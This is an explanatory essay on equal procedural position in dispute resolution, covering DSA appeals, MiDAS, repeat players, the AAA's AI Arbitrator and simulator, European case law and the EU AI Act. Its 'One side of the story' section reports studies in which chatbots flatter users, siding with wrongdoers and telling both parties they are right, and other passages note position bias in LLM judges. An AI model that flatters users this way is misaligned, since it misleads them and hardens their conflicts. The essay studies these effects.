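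Users won 35% of the reviewed suspension cases, but that rate may not hold for the cases that ended in default, because platforms may have sent content mainly where they expected to win. Or they may have sent whatever they could find. The centre says platforms sometimes could not locate the content, and sometimes sent only the text of a user's profile. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube said it had sent nothing during an earlier period because the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data.

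A similar pattern appears at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that 84.4% of its concluded proceedings in 2025 went against the platform. In cases about restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to provide, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. When User Rights carried out a substantive legal review, it rejected the platform's assessment 72.1% of the time. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software and advice.

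A platform risks much less by not responding than a debtor does. A court can enforce a default judgment by taking part of the debtor's wages, but decisions under Article 21 are not binding. At User Rights, the final treatment of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of cases involving Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Users who challenged Meta got what they had asked for less than 7% of the time, and many won their case without getting their post or account back.

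Most complaints never reach an outside body. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems in two years, and that platforms reversed about 30% of them. The success rate is higher at the dispute bodies, but the two rates are hard to compare. The cases that reach those bodies are not a random sample, and a platform can lose there by failing to send the content under dispute, which cannot happen in an internal appeal.

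### An automated accusation of fraud

A public authority can both accuse someone and judge the case, as Michigan's unemployment agency did between 2013 and 2015. Its computer system, MiDAS, compared records from employers and claimants and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, with ten days to reply. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human review. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment, and the state could collect by seizing wages and tax refunds.

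Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency often sent it to an online account that they had stopped checking when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the fully automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

At that rate, 1,000 findings would include 930 mistakes. If 10% of the wrongly accused people had successfully appealed, 837 would still have had a false fraud finding against them. The 93% applies only to cases that ended in an automated finding of fraud, so it does not measure how often the system's first suspicion was wrong. It also does not separate the effect of the short deadline from that of poor data and faulty rules. But it is far more informative than a success rate among appeals, because it comes from a review that included findings nobody had contested.

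### High win rates and strong cases

Parties that start cases often win most of them. This may be because the procedure favours them, or because they file only when they expect to win. In the invented example below, two groups of 100 claims have the same result.

| | Careful claimants, fair procedure | Careless claimants, unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims, all won | 90 | 60 |
| Invalid claims won by default | 0 | 30 |
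| Invalid claims lost | 10 | 10 |
| Claimants' win rate | 90% | 90% |

Every outcome in the first group is right, but a third of the claimants' wins in the second are undeserved. The win rate alone would not distinguish the groups, but rechecking a random sample of the wins, including defaults, soon would.

People have long argued about the right to start a dispute over an internet domain name. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a trademark owner can ask for the transfer or cancellation of a domain name that someone else registered in bad faith. Only the trademark owner can start the procedure, and the owner also chooses which approved organisation will handle the case. The domain holder has 20 days to respond. If the holder doesn't respond, the complainant still has to prove its case, but the panel hears only one side.

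Critics argued that these organisations had a financial reason to favour complainants, who bring them business. In 2001 the Canadian law professor Michael Geist found that complainants won about 83% of cases before a single panellist and about 60% before a panel of three. Geist saw the gap as a sign of bias, because the organisation alone appoints a single panellist, while both parties help choose a panel of three.

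The same gap could arise because single-panellist and three-panellist cases differ to begin with. A domain holder who never responds cannot ask for three panellists, so undefended cases tend to go to one panellist. A holder who pays extra for a larger panel probably has a defence strong enough to justify the fee. Comparing only cases with a response would remove part of this difference, and assigning panel sizes at random would remove the rest.

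A win rate near 50% would not prove that a procedure is fair either. Prescott and Sanchez draw on Priest and Klein, who showed in 1984 that the cases reaching a verdict are not typical of all disputes. If both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle and avoid the cost of a trial, so the court is left with the uncertain cases. A judge with a mild bias towards claimants could still produce a rate close to 50%, because the parties would account for the bias when deciding which cases to settle.

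The evidence is better when it does not depend on which cases parties chose to bring or defend. The YouTube audit used music of known copyright status, and the Franklin County study compared everyone eligible with everyone ineligible. However, neither measures what a party gains simply from being the one that starts the dispute.

To measure that gain, a researcher would have to keep the dispute the same and change who opens it:

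initiator's advantage = chance that the builder wins after filing − chance that the builder wins after the homeowner files.

Courts can rarely run the same dispute twice with a different party starting it, but this would be fairly easy with an AI judge and simulated parties. A builder would demand $8,000 in one version, and a homeowner would demand a repair in the other, with the same contract and photographs in both. Each version would need new statements, because a claim and a defence have to address different things. The researcher could also keep the speaking order the same, so that any difference in the result would not come from who spoke last.

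Running the experiment with and without defaults would show where the advantage comes from. Suppose both parties always respond, and the builder wins 60% of the cases it files and 50% of the cases the homeowner files. The ten-point gap would come from framing the case. If the researcher then let some respondents stay silent and the gap grew to 40 points, the other 30 would come from the default rule.

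## Unequal access to the system that decides

Two parties can have the same turns and still have unequal access to the system that decides their dispute. Suppose an AI model will decide the $8,000 bathroom dispute. The builder may have tested several drafts on the model before filing, which helps with wording. The builder may also know how the model ruled in earlier disputes over leaks, which helps in choosing which cases to bring and which to settle. Or the model may have received submissions only from the builder, so the homeowner's evidence has no influence. Limits on access can also keep a party from starting a case, as most uploaders cannot start a claim through YouTube's Content ID.

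### Ten drafts against one

Suppose the builder and the homeowner have equally strong cases and write equally well. Suppose also that the judge's scores for their drafts are independent draws from the same distribution. The homeowner writes one draft and submits it. The builder writes ten, has the judge score them all and submits the best.

If the judge always gives the same text the same score, the builder wins whenever the best of the 11 drafts is one of the builder's ten. Every draft is equally likely to be the best, so the builder wins 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. If the builder picks the best of *n* drafts and the homeowner the best of *m*,

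builder's chance of winning = *n*/(*n* + *m*).

The first few extra drafts add the most to a side's chance of winning. Against an opponent who writes one draft, a side that writes two wins 67% of the time. That rises to 75% with three drafts, 83% with five and 99% with a hundred. If both sides write ten, each wins 50% of the time.

A noisy judge weakens the advantage, because a draft may have scored well in rehearsal by luck. Let *r* be the correlation between the scores a judge gives the same text on two readings. If scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a draft that scored *x* in rehearsal will on average score *rx* in the real case. The best of ten drafts averages about 1.54 in rehearsal, so with *r* = 0.5 it would average only 0.77 in the real case. The table gives the builder's chance of winning with the best of ten drafts, assuming scores follow a normal distribution.

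| Correlation between two readings | Homeowner writes one draft | Homeowner picks the best of three | Homeowner picks the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfectly consistent) | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 60% | 50% |
| 0 (pure noise) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A noisy judge is a poor remedy because it also makes the stronger case less likely to win. But a consistent judge can favor the party with more practice over the one with the better case. If the homeowner has the better case and their drafts score one standard deviation higher on average, the builder wins 24% of the time when each side writes one draft. If the builder writes ten drafts and submits the best, while the homeowner writes only one, the builder wins about 68% of the time.

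Real drafts would not be independent, because they all describe the same pipe and the same invoice. Ten nearly identical drafts would give the builder almost no advantage. But a builder who learns why a draft scored badly can fix the problem instead of hoping the next one scores better by chance, which could make rehearsal more valuable than the formula implies.

### A case before the AI arbitrator

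The American Arbitration Association (AAA) runs both the AI Arbitrator and the Resolution Simulator, so it is a useful real example. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the following procedure for the real cases:

1. The claimant files online, agrees to the AI process, describes the dispute, states the amount claimed and pays $2,500. If no earlier contract provides for arbitration with the association, both parties must sign an agreement to arbitrate.
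2. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the AI process and may send a brief response. If the respondent refuses but a contract requires arbitration with the association, the case moves to the traditional procedure. The claimant gets the fee back.
3. The claimant submits its arguments and evidence within ten business days. The respondent then has ten business days to answer, and the claimant has another ten to reply.
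4. The parties check and comment on the AI's summaries of their submissions.
5. The AI prepares a draft award with brief reasons.
6. A human arbitrator, whom the AI has selected from the association's roster, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

The claimant therefore speaks first and last. A respondent who files a counterclaim, which also costs $2,500, can submit a further reply, but only about the counterclaim. Once the respondent has agreed to the process, the case continues even if the respondent submits nothing. If the claimant submits nothing and there is no counterclaim, the association closes the case.

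Within a case, both sides have the same access to the software, and neither sees its analysis or draft award.

The American Arbitration Association reports that the service began with construction disputes and now also covers commercial ones. Its *Release Notes* of July 2026 state that the service handles only claims for money and does not offer binding arbitration in California. Evidence about the service's decisions is scarce. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that the service had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it.

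### A simulator for one party

A party can use the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator without the other party's agreement. The association announced it on 4 March 2026 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The product page later gave August as the launch date and added commercial disputes, but excluded international ones and those between healthcare payers and providers. According to the July release notes, users can choose arbitration or simulated arbitration from the same login.

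The association gave the simulator the AI Arbitrator's reasoning and analysis, and says it also trained the tool on its own case data and awards. The user can correct the AI's summaries, and the analysis of each issue cites the record. A party who rehearses therefore sees the kind of analysis and draft decision that the real procedure hides from both sides.

The two important differences are that no human arbitrator reviews the simulated decision and that the user supplies the other side's case. The American Arbitration Association describes the tool as "neutral by design" because it weighs both sides' arguments, but it can weigh only what the user uploads. If the builder doesn't know that the homeowner has a photograph of the new joint dripping, the homeowner's simulated case won't include it.

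Both differences make the rehearsal a less reliable guide to the real decision, much as a lower correlation does in the table. It is hard to say how much less reliable. If the service had issued no awards by March 2026, there were no real decisions yet to compare with simulated ones.

*The AAA AI Arbitrator* (American Arbitration Association, June 2026) stresses that the simulator is a separate planning tool and does not resolve disputes. That distinction matters for the legal status of the output, but it does not make practice less valuable. The law firm Dechert tells parties they can use the simulator to "trial-run their dispute packages".

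The homeowner can rehearse too. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the homeowner's main submission is due 30 business days after the builder files. By then the homeowner has the builder's arguments and could upload them to the simulator instead of guessing. The builder could do the same with the homeowner's answer before writing the final reply. The builder's advantage is therefore unlimited time to rehearse before filing and one more chance to use the simulator before a final submission.

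A party that has used a simulator also benefits more from the right to refuse AI arbitration. Suppose a building firm has ten disputes with customers, and the simulator predicts that the firm will win six. The firm could propose AI arbitration for those six and use the traditional procedure for the other four. The customers would still have to agree, but without a simulation of their own they would have less information than the firm. If the predictions were any good, the firm would win more than its usual share of AI cases, even though the software treated both sides equally.

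Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine?* warns that a party with more resources could also use a simulated decision to press its opponent into a poor settlement. The article contrasts the simulator with SCC Express, a service of the Stockholm arbitration institute SCC in which a human expert hears both sides and gives a nonbinding assessment within 21 days. Both parties must consent to the process. This protects the opponent better, but it costs more, takes longer, and doesn't let a party examine the weaknesses of its own case in private.

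### Parties that come back

Even without a simulator, a company that takes part in many disputes can learn how a judge decides. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter made the classic argument about such companies in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which contrasts *repeat players*, such as insurance companies, with *one-shotters*, who rarely go to court.

Repeat players know what to expect, can rewrite their contracts after a defeat and deal regularly with the people who run the courts. They can also spread their risks, so a firm with a hundred similar cases can accept losing one if its approach works well on average, while a homeowner with a single case cannot. They can influence the rules too, by settling cases that might set a bad precedent for them and fighting those likely to set a good one.

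Later studies of employment arbitration found the pattern that Galanter's argument predicts. Lisa Bingham's *Employment Arbitration: The Repeat Player Effect* (1997) examined 270 awards from the American Arbitration Association. Employees recovered 48% of what they had demanded when the employer appeared once, but only 11% when the employer appeared more than once.

Alexander Colvin (2011) used a larger set of the association's cases in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration*. Of 3,945 cases under employers' own arbitration procedures, 1,213 ended in an award after a hearing, and employees won 21.4% of those. They won less often and received less money when the employer had been in several cases. They also did worse when the employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once.

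Colvin and Gough (2015) found both effects again in 2,802 awards. *The Arbitration Epidemic* (Stone and Colvin, 2015) puts the employee's chance of winning at 17.9% when an employer appeared before an arbitrator for the first time, 15.3% after four cases with the same arbitrator, and 4.5% after 25.

These figures do not prove that arbitrators favour returning employers. An experienced employer may recognise and settle the cases it is likely to lose, so that only its stronger cases reach a decision. In the invented example below, two employers each face 100 claims, half of which are valid, and the arbitrator never makes a mistake.

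| | One-time employers | Repeat employer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims settled | 0 | 40 |
| Valid claims decided, all won by the employee | 50 | 10 |
| Invalid claims decided, all lost by the employee | 50 | 50 |
| Employee win rate among decided cases | 50% | 17% |

Forty of the repeat employer's employees received a settlement and nobody lost a valid claim, although those employees appear to do much worse. How well they did overall depends on the settlement amounts, which studies of awards cannot measure.

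Evidence from consumer cases partly supports this objection. The Searle Civil Justice Institute (2009), in *Consumer Arbitration Before the American Arbitration Association*, studied 301 awards. Consumers who brought claims won something in 51.8% of cases against repeat businesses and 55.3% of cases against other businesses, a difference that could be due to chance. Using a second definition of a repeat business, the researchers found some evidence of an effect, but they thought that better screening of cases by those businesses might explain it.

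Settlement is a weaker explanation for employees' worse results before an arbitrator the employer has met before, since an employer has reason to settle its losing cases whoever is deciding them. But employers that meet the same arbitrator many times also tend to have the most cases and the most legal experience. Employers may also return to arbitrators who have ruled for them before, in which case they would benefit from knowing past decisions even if no arbitrator changed how they ruled.

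Egan, Matvos and Seru (2018) examined that last possibility in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, using about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokerage firms. Both sides received the same randomly generated list of possible arbitrators and had an equal right to reject names. Some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry more than others did, and the parties ended up with industry-friendly arbitrators 40% more often than with consumer-friendly ones. This is stronger evidence than a difference in win rates, because the firms did not control which names appeared on the lists. The right to reject names helped the firms more because they knew the arbitrators' records.

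The AAA's AI process removes some of this advantage because the software chooses the human arbitrator. But a party that knows the roster still has some influence, since the rules allow parties to object to an arbitrator for reasons such as bias, and the association then replaces that arbitrator.

If a model makes the decision, the parties may compete over which model to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* notes that different models, and different versions of one model, reach systematically different results. A company that knows which version favours it has an incentive to name that version in its contracts. Learning a human arbitrator's habits requires years of past awards, but anyone with access to a model can test it on thousands of invented disputes. What they learn about the model may also become outdated faster, because an update can change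 how it decides.

### One side of the story

Many people now describe a conflict to a chatbot and ask who is right. The chatbot gets only one account, from the user its developers trained it to please. A homeowner in a dispute with a builder might leave out a warning about an old pipe, and even an honest homeowner can't supply photographs that only the builder has.

Missing facts are only part of the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts where the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. Missing facts cannot explain the difference, because the readers and the models had read the same one-sided accounts. The readers may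 have misjudged some posts, but probably not half of them.

In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for this kind of flattery, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models the same moral conflicts from each side's perspective, much as a swap test gives a judge two texts in both orders. In 48% of cases, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong. If exactly one side was at fault in each conflict, at least 24% of all answers were wrong, because each of these cases included one wrong answer out of two.

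This bias is harder to notice than position bias because each user sees only one answer. A user told that they did nothing wrong has no reason to suspect that the AI would have told the other person the same.

Agreement from a chatbot can also affect how people approach a conflict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these responses as better and trusted that model more, so developers who train on user approval may make their models more flattering.

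A simple negotiation shows how this could prevent a settlement. Suppose going to arbitration would cost the builder and the homeowner $1,000 each, and the winner gets the full $8,000. If both think the case could go either way, the builder expects to gain

0.5 × $8,000 − $1,000 = $3,000,

and the homeowner expects to lose

0.5 × $8,000 + $1,000 = $5,000.

Any payment between $3,000 and $5,000 would leave both the builder and the homeowner better off than arbitration. But if each has consulted a chatbot and believes they have an 80% chance of winning, the builder won't accept less than $5,400 and the homeowner won't pay more than $2,600, so no payment is acceptable to both. Equal access to the chatbot does not help here, because each of them has used it alone.

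The experiments used models available in 2025, and newer ones may flatter less. The experiments also used general chatbots, whereas the AAA's simulator prompts users for both sides' materials and produces a structured analysis. Wolters Kluwer warns that the simulator could still reinforce the submitting party's account. Researchers could measure this by having a builder and a homeowner each prepare an upload about the same dispute and then comparing the simulated decisions.

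Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy in their 2026 study. It is one-sided too, but in consultancy an adviser tries to persuade a separate judge. A person who consults a chatbot about a quarrel argues their own case, gives the only account of what happened, and is also the chatbot's customer.

### Help for a party without a lawyer

Cheap simulation could also reduce inequality, because companies with experienced lawyers can already rehearse their cases. A lawyer who has argued fifty construction cases can predict the other side's defence and knows which documents arbitrators find convincing. The homeowner usually lacks that experience and can't afford to hire someone who has it. A simulator trained on past awards would give the homeowner some of the same knowledge.

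The draft formula supports this argument. A homeowner who writes one draft wins 9% of the time against a builder who submits the best of ten. Writing three drafts and submitting the best would raise the homeowner's chance to 23%, and writing ten would raise it to 50%. If the homeowner stays at one draft while the builder goes from ten to twenty, the builder's chance rises only from 91% to 95%. A tool that gave everyone a few more drafts would therefore help the less prepared party most, if that party used it.

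People without lawyers have a lot of room to improve. Colvin and Gough found that employees who represented themselves settled less often, won fewer of the cases that reached a hearing and received smaller awards. Some of them may have had weaker cases that no lawyer would take, so better preparation would probably not close the whole gap. But a simulator could still help people with weak cases by showing them that their case is weak before they spend $2,500 on filing.

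Georgetown Law makes a related argument that an AI arbitrator could open arbitration to individuals and small businesses by lowering its cost. In a dispute like the one over the builder's $8,000 invoice, a claimant who has to spend most of that amount on lawyers and fees may never file.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) does not yet aim its simulator at such people. It describes the intended users as legal teams, businesses and counsel, who are asked to upload legal authority and the arguments for both sides. A homeowner who has never seen a construction claim would find it hard to write the builder's best case, and beating a weak version of that case could make the homeowner overconfident. For people without lawyers, the AAA's *AI Tools and Technology* lists a separate chatbot-style guide to preparing and presenting a case.

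The effect on equality therefore depends on who uses the simulator and how well they can represent an opponent they have not yet heard from. Giving both parties the same access would solve only the first problem. Representing the opponent becomes easier once the parties have exchanged submissions, because each can then test its case against the other side's actual arguments.

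## What equal procedural position means

Equal position can mean at least three things, and a procedure can achieve one without the others.

- *Identical rules*: both parties get the same number of statements and the same length limits, deadlines, fees and tools.
- *An equal chance to answer*: before the decision, each party can respond to every new point that anyone has made against it, and the judge reads the response. Somebody has to finish, so final statements may answer earlier points but not raise new ones.
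- *Role invariance*: a party's chance of winning is the same whichever role it holds, if its evidence, skill and money stay the same.

In the dispute over the $8,000 invoice, role invariance with respect to filing means

P(builder wins | builder files) = P(builder wins | homeowner files).

The two probabilities don't have to be 50%. A builder with a strong case could win 90% of the time in either role.

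Three invented procedures show how a procedure can meet one standard without meeting another. In the first, the builder and the homeowner each write one statement of 1,000 words without seeing the other's. In the second, they take turns until neither has a new point to answer, but the party who did not file gets twice as many words and an extra month, to make up for the other side's head start. In the third, they exchange statements simultaneously, then exchange replies that may not raise anything new, but the platform puts the filing party's papers first, and the judge tends to favour what it reads first.

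| Procedure | Identical rules | Equal chance to answer | Builder wins after filing | Builder wins after homeowner files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One statement each | Yes | No | 60% | 60% |
| Extra time and words for the respondent | No | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Statements, then replies | Yes | Yes | 70% | 55% |

Filing changes the result only in the third procedure, although that procedure looks the fairest. If a coin toss decided who came first on the page, the builder would have a 62.5% chance before the toss, whoever had filed. Page order would still matter after the toss, so the procedure would be role-invariant for filing but not for page order.

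Identical rules can also favour whoever is better at using them. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists open questions about AI in court, including how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't.

Role invariance does not guarantee good decisions either. A judge who never errs satisfies it, because the party in the right wins in whichever role it has, but so does a judge who ignores the case file and tosses a coin.

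### Should role effects go?

The case for removing role effects is short:

1. Outcomes should depend on the merits.
2. Parties get their roles without regard to the merits.
3. Roles change outcomes.
4. Therefore, procedures should remove the effect of roles.

Read strictly, the opening premise would rule out deadlines, since a homeowner who misses one can lose for a reason that has nothing to do with the leak. Few people would abolish deadlines, because disputes could then go on indefinitely. A more plausible version of the premise is that anything other than the merits needs a good reason to affect the outcome. This version still counts against role effects, but it allows exceptions.

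The premise about how parties get their roles holds in experiments that assign sides at random. It often fails in real disputes, because claimants select their cases, and so the fact that someone filed can be evidence. Suppose 70% of the claims builders file are valid, and the file contains evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the claim is invalid. A judge who takes both facts into account gets odds of

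(70/30) × (1/2) = 7/6,

or a 54% chance that the builder is right. A judge who ignores who filed starts from even odds and ends at 33%. The two would decide the case differently, and as long as the 70% figure holds, the judge who uses it will make fewer mistakes over many cases.

The figure might not stay accurate for long. Once builders learn that filing gives them a head start, they have reason to file weaker claims, and the head start then produces errors. The homeowner also has no good way to answer a statistic about other builders. Civil courts generally put the burden of proof on the claimant instead, so the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

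Whether roles change outcomes depends on the judge and the procedure. Some LLM judges reverse their verdict in a large share of close cases when two texts swap positions, while Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect in the science debates. Researchers can settle the premise that roles change outcomes only for a particular judge on a particular kind of case.

Even if all three premises are true, removing a single role effect can make a procedure less equal. In a criminal trial, the prosecution chooses the charge and can draw on the state's investigators, while many systems give the accused the last word. Suppose the prosecution's advantages and the defence's last word are each worth ten percentage points. Abolishing the last word to make the trial more equal would then give the prosecution a ten-point advantage. Whether the two effects cancel out is an empirical question, and the German sentencing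 research suggests that speaking last may help the defence less than it seems to.

The burden of proof in criminal cases has a different justification, which is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. It would therefore make sense even if the two sides were equal in every other respect.

Equality can also cost accuracy. The invented figures below show how often a judge finds for the side that is in the right.

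| Procedure | Right side holds the better role | Right side holds the worse role | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Replies in turn | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Banning replies would remove a 20-point role effect, but it would leave every party with a good case worse off. Even in the worse role, such a party's chance of winning would fall from 70% to 65%. Only parties with bad cases would gain. The argument therefore supports removing a role effect when it has no such justification and the remedy does no more harm than the effect.

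### The official who spoke last

European human rights law has dealt with similar problems for decades through equality of arms, which is part of the right to a fair hearing under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. This principle forbids putting one party at a substantial disadvantage to the other, but doesn't require identical rules for both. The European Court of Human Rights said in *Dombo Beheer BV v The Netherlands* (1993) that states have more latitude in civil cases than in criminal ones.

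Two of the European Court of Human Rights' best-known cases concern an official who was not a party. In *Borgers v. Belgium* (1991), a Belgian lawyer, André Borgers, had received a suspended prison sentence for forgery. When he appealed to Belgium's Court of Cassation, an *avocat général*, a legal official who advises that court, spoke after the defence and recommended dismissing the appeal. Borgers had not seen the recommendation in advance, and Belgian law barred him from answering it, even in writing. The official then joined the judges while they deliberated in private, though without a vote.

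The Belgian government replied that the official was independent and often sided with convicted people. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation. It accepted that nobody doubted the official's objectivity, but held that by recommending a result he became, for Borgers, "objectively speaking his ally or his opponent". Borgers had a clear interest in answering before argument closed. The official's part in the private deliberations made the inequality worse, because it gave him another chance to press his view without contradiction.

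Ten years later, in *Kress v. France* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights separated the issues more carefully. Marlène Kress, left severely disabled after an operation, had sued a Strasbourg hospital and lost. At the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, an official called the Government Commissioner spoke after both sides' lawyers. Despite the title, the Commissioner was an independent member of the court.

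Kress complained that she could neither read the Commissioner's submissions before the hearing nor answer them during it. The court found no breach of equality of arms, because the hospital and the judges had not seen the submissions beforehand either. But it held that a fair trial also includes a separate right to know and comment on everything submitted to influence the decision, even by an independent official. Both parties can be denied this right even when they are treated equally.

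Three safeguards satisfied this right in France. Before the hearing, lawyers could ask the Commissioner for the general direction of the submissions. Parties could send the judges a written note after the hearing, as Kress's lawyer did. And if the Commissioner raised a ground that neither side had argued, the presiding judge would adjourn so that both could address it.

France still lost on the deliberations, which the Commissioner attended without voting. The government argued that the Commissioner was one of the judges, but the court replied that a judge cannot abstain from voting. The court also relied on appearances, because a litigant who hears the Commissioner argue against her and then sees the same person withdraw with the judges may reasonably feel that the other side has an ally in the room. It weighed that concern against the benefit of having someone present who knew the file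 well, and put the litigant's interest first.

The court did not find in either judgment that the official had changed the result, so it did not apply anything like role invariance. A dissent in *Kress*, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, criticizes the court's concern with appearances. It notes that nobody had questioned the Commissioner's impartiality and that many authors think the doctrine has gone "much too far". This objection has some force if accuracy is the only goal. But a losing party usually cannot test whether a private conversation affected the verdict, so a rule that required proof would protect very few people.

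A party has a right to an opportunity, whether or not it takes it. In a later case that Lexploria summarises, a party did not send a note because it doubted that notes helped, and the court found no violation on that point.

Replies also take time. In 2000 the Court of Justice of the European Communities refused to let a company reply to the court's Advocate General, an independent adviser who speaks last. According to *Kress*, the court reasoned that the other parties would then need a corresponding right to reply, which would considerably lengthen the procedure. It could instead reopen the hearing if a case depended on an argument that the parties had not debated.

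AI software that analyses a case after the parties have finished has a role much like that of these officials. In the American Arbitration Association's service, for example, neither party sees the analysis or the draft award that the human arbitrator receives. If a European court worked this way, the reasoning in *Kress* suggests that whether the parties have a right to comment on the analysis would be a harder issue than equality of arms, since neither side would see it. A court could defend the secrecy by comparing the draft to a judge's working notes. A party could answer that the software, like the Commissioner, recommends a result and has no vote. The analogy is imperfect, because the cases concern human officials in public courts.

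### Being heard for its own sake

People may care about a chance to answer even when it makes no difference to the result. In the 1970s, the American psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began an influential line of research on why people value control over how their case is presented. Their explanation was largely that control over the process gives people some control over the outcome. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) describes later work that went beyond this explanation. Folger found in 1977 that having a voice made people feel less unjustly treated even when it did not improve their result. Lind and colleagues found in 1990 that having a voice raised judgments of fairness even when it came too late to change the decision.

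Voice can affect people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) reports an economic experiment with human decision-makers. People who could state their opinion before a decision were kinder to the decision-maker afterwards, whatever the decision was.

Similar effects appear when the decision-maker is a machine. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of decisions about a fictional man who lost every time. The cases concerned a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail, and a prison sentence. The researchers varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. At the algorithm's hearing, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words.

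Participants rated human proceedings as fairer overall, but a hearing raised the ratings of both human and algorithmic proceedings. An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision could seem as fair as a person who did neither. In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap between human and machine than whether Smith seemed to have had a voice. This suggests that people judge fairness partly on instrumental grounds.

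Wang and colleagues tested the instrumental explanation more directly. They showed each of 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and some let rejected applicants request a human review. If people wanted this appeal only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more when mistakes were more common.

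Offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points on average. The researchers could rule out a change in this effect of more than three points in either direction as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. Involving a human in the original decision raised the chance by about 27 points, roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

This result fits the idea that people value procedure partly for its own sake, but applicants may also have doubted that appeals would work in a system that made so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. The appeal was also to a person, so the result is weaker evidence about the value of being heard by an AI.

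The same research gives a reason not to use perceived fairness as a test of equal position. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Letting a human make the final decision on an algorithm's recommendation closed the gap in perceived fairness, though only partly among Black liberals, even when the human hardly checked anything. Among White and conservative participants, the gap closed completely. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. A builder and a homeowner could both be satisfied with such a process even if the order of their statements had decided the case.

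### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as *high-risk*. These uses are allowed, but providers must manage the risks to people's rights and show that their systems work accurately, and humans must oversee the systems. High-risk uses include helping a court to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. They also include similar uses in *alternative dispute resolution*, which means settling disputes outside court, for example through arbitration or mediation.

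Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether an AI tool used in a dispute outside court is high-risk depends on whether the outcome has legal effects for at least one party. The table applies the draft to several tools that might appear in the invoice dispute.

| Tool | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
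| Software that drafts a court judgment | Yes | It helps the court apply the law to the facts |
| Software that drafts a binding arbitration award | Yes | The award has legal effects |
| Software that supports a nonbinding recommendation | No | The outcome has no legal effects |
| Software that only sorts new claims by type | Usually not | An exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks |
| The builder's own simulator or drafting tool | No | A party is using it, not the court or arbitrator |

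The draft classifies software by its purpose, so having a human sign the award would not change the software's classification. AI that assists the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act would probably fall outside this category, because those bodies issue nonbinding decisions.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duties start to apply to this group of systems.

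Separate rules for consumer disputes are closer to the right to be heard. The European Commission notes that amendments adopted in 2025 require dispute bodies to tell parties when a decision involves automated means, and let them request human review of the outcome. The rules cover all automated means, including software that does not count as AI.

The classification leaves a gap when parties have unequal access to AI. A builder who rehearses a claim fifty times on a private simulator is using a party's tool, so the duties for AI in dispute resolution would not cover the simulator, however much the rehearsal affects the result. Those duties concern the quality of the system that decides the dispute. An accurate system would often make the parties' procedural positions matter less, but only as a side effect.

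### Debaters without a stake

When two AI models debate for oversight, none of the reasons for being fair to the parties applies in the usual way. The builder loses $8,000 if the verdict is wrong, but a model that argues for the wrong answer to a mathematics problem has no money at stake and did not choose the dispute, and often the researcher assigned it that answer. In many experiments the same model plays both sides, so one copy's loss is another copy's win.

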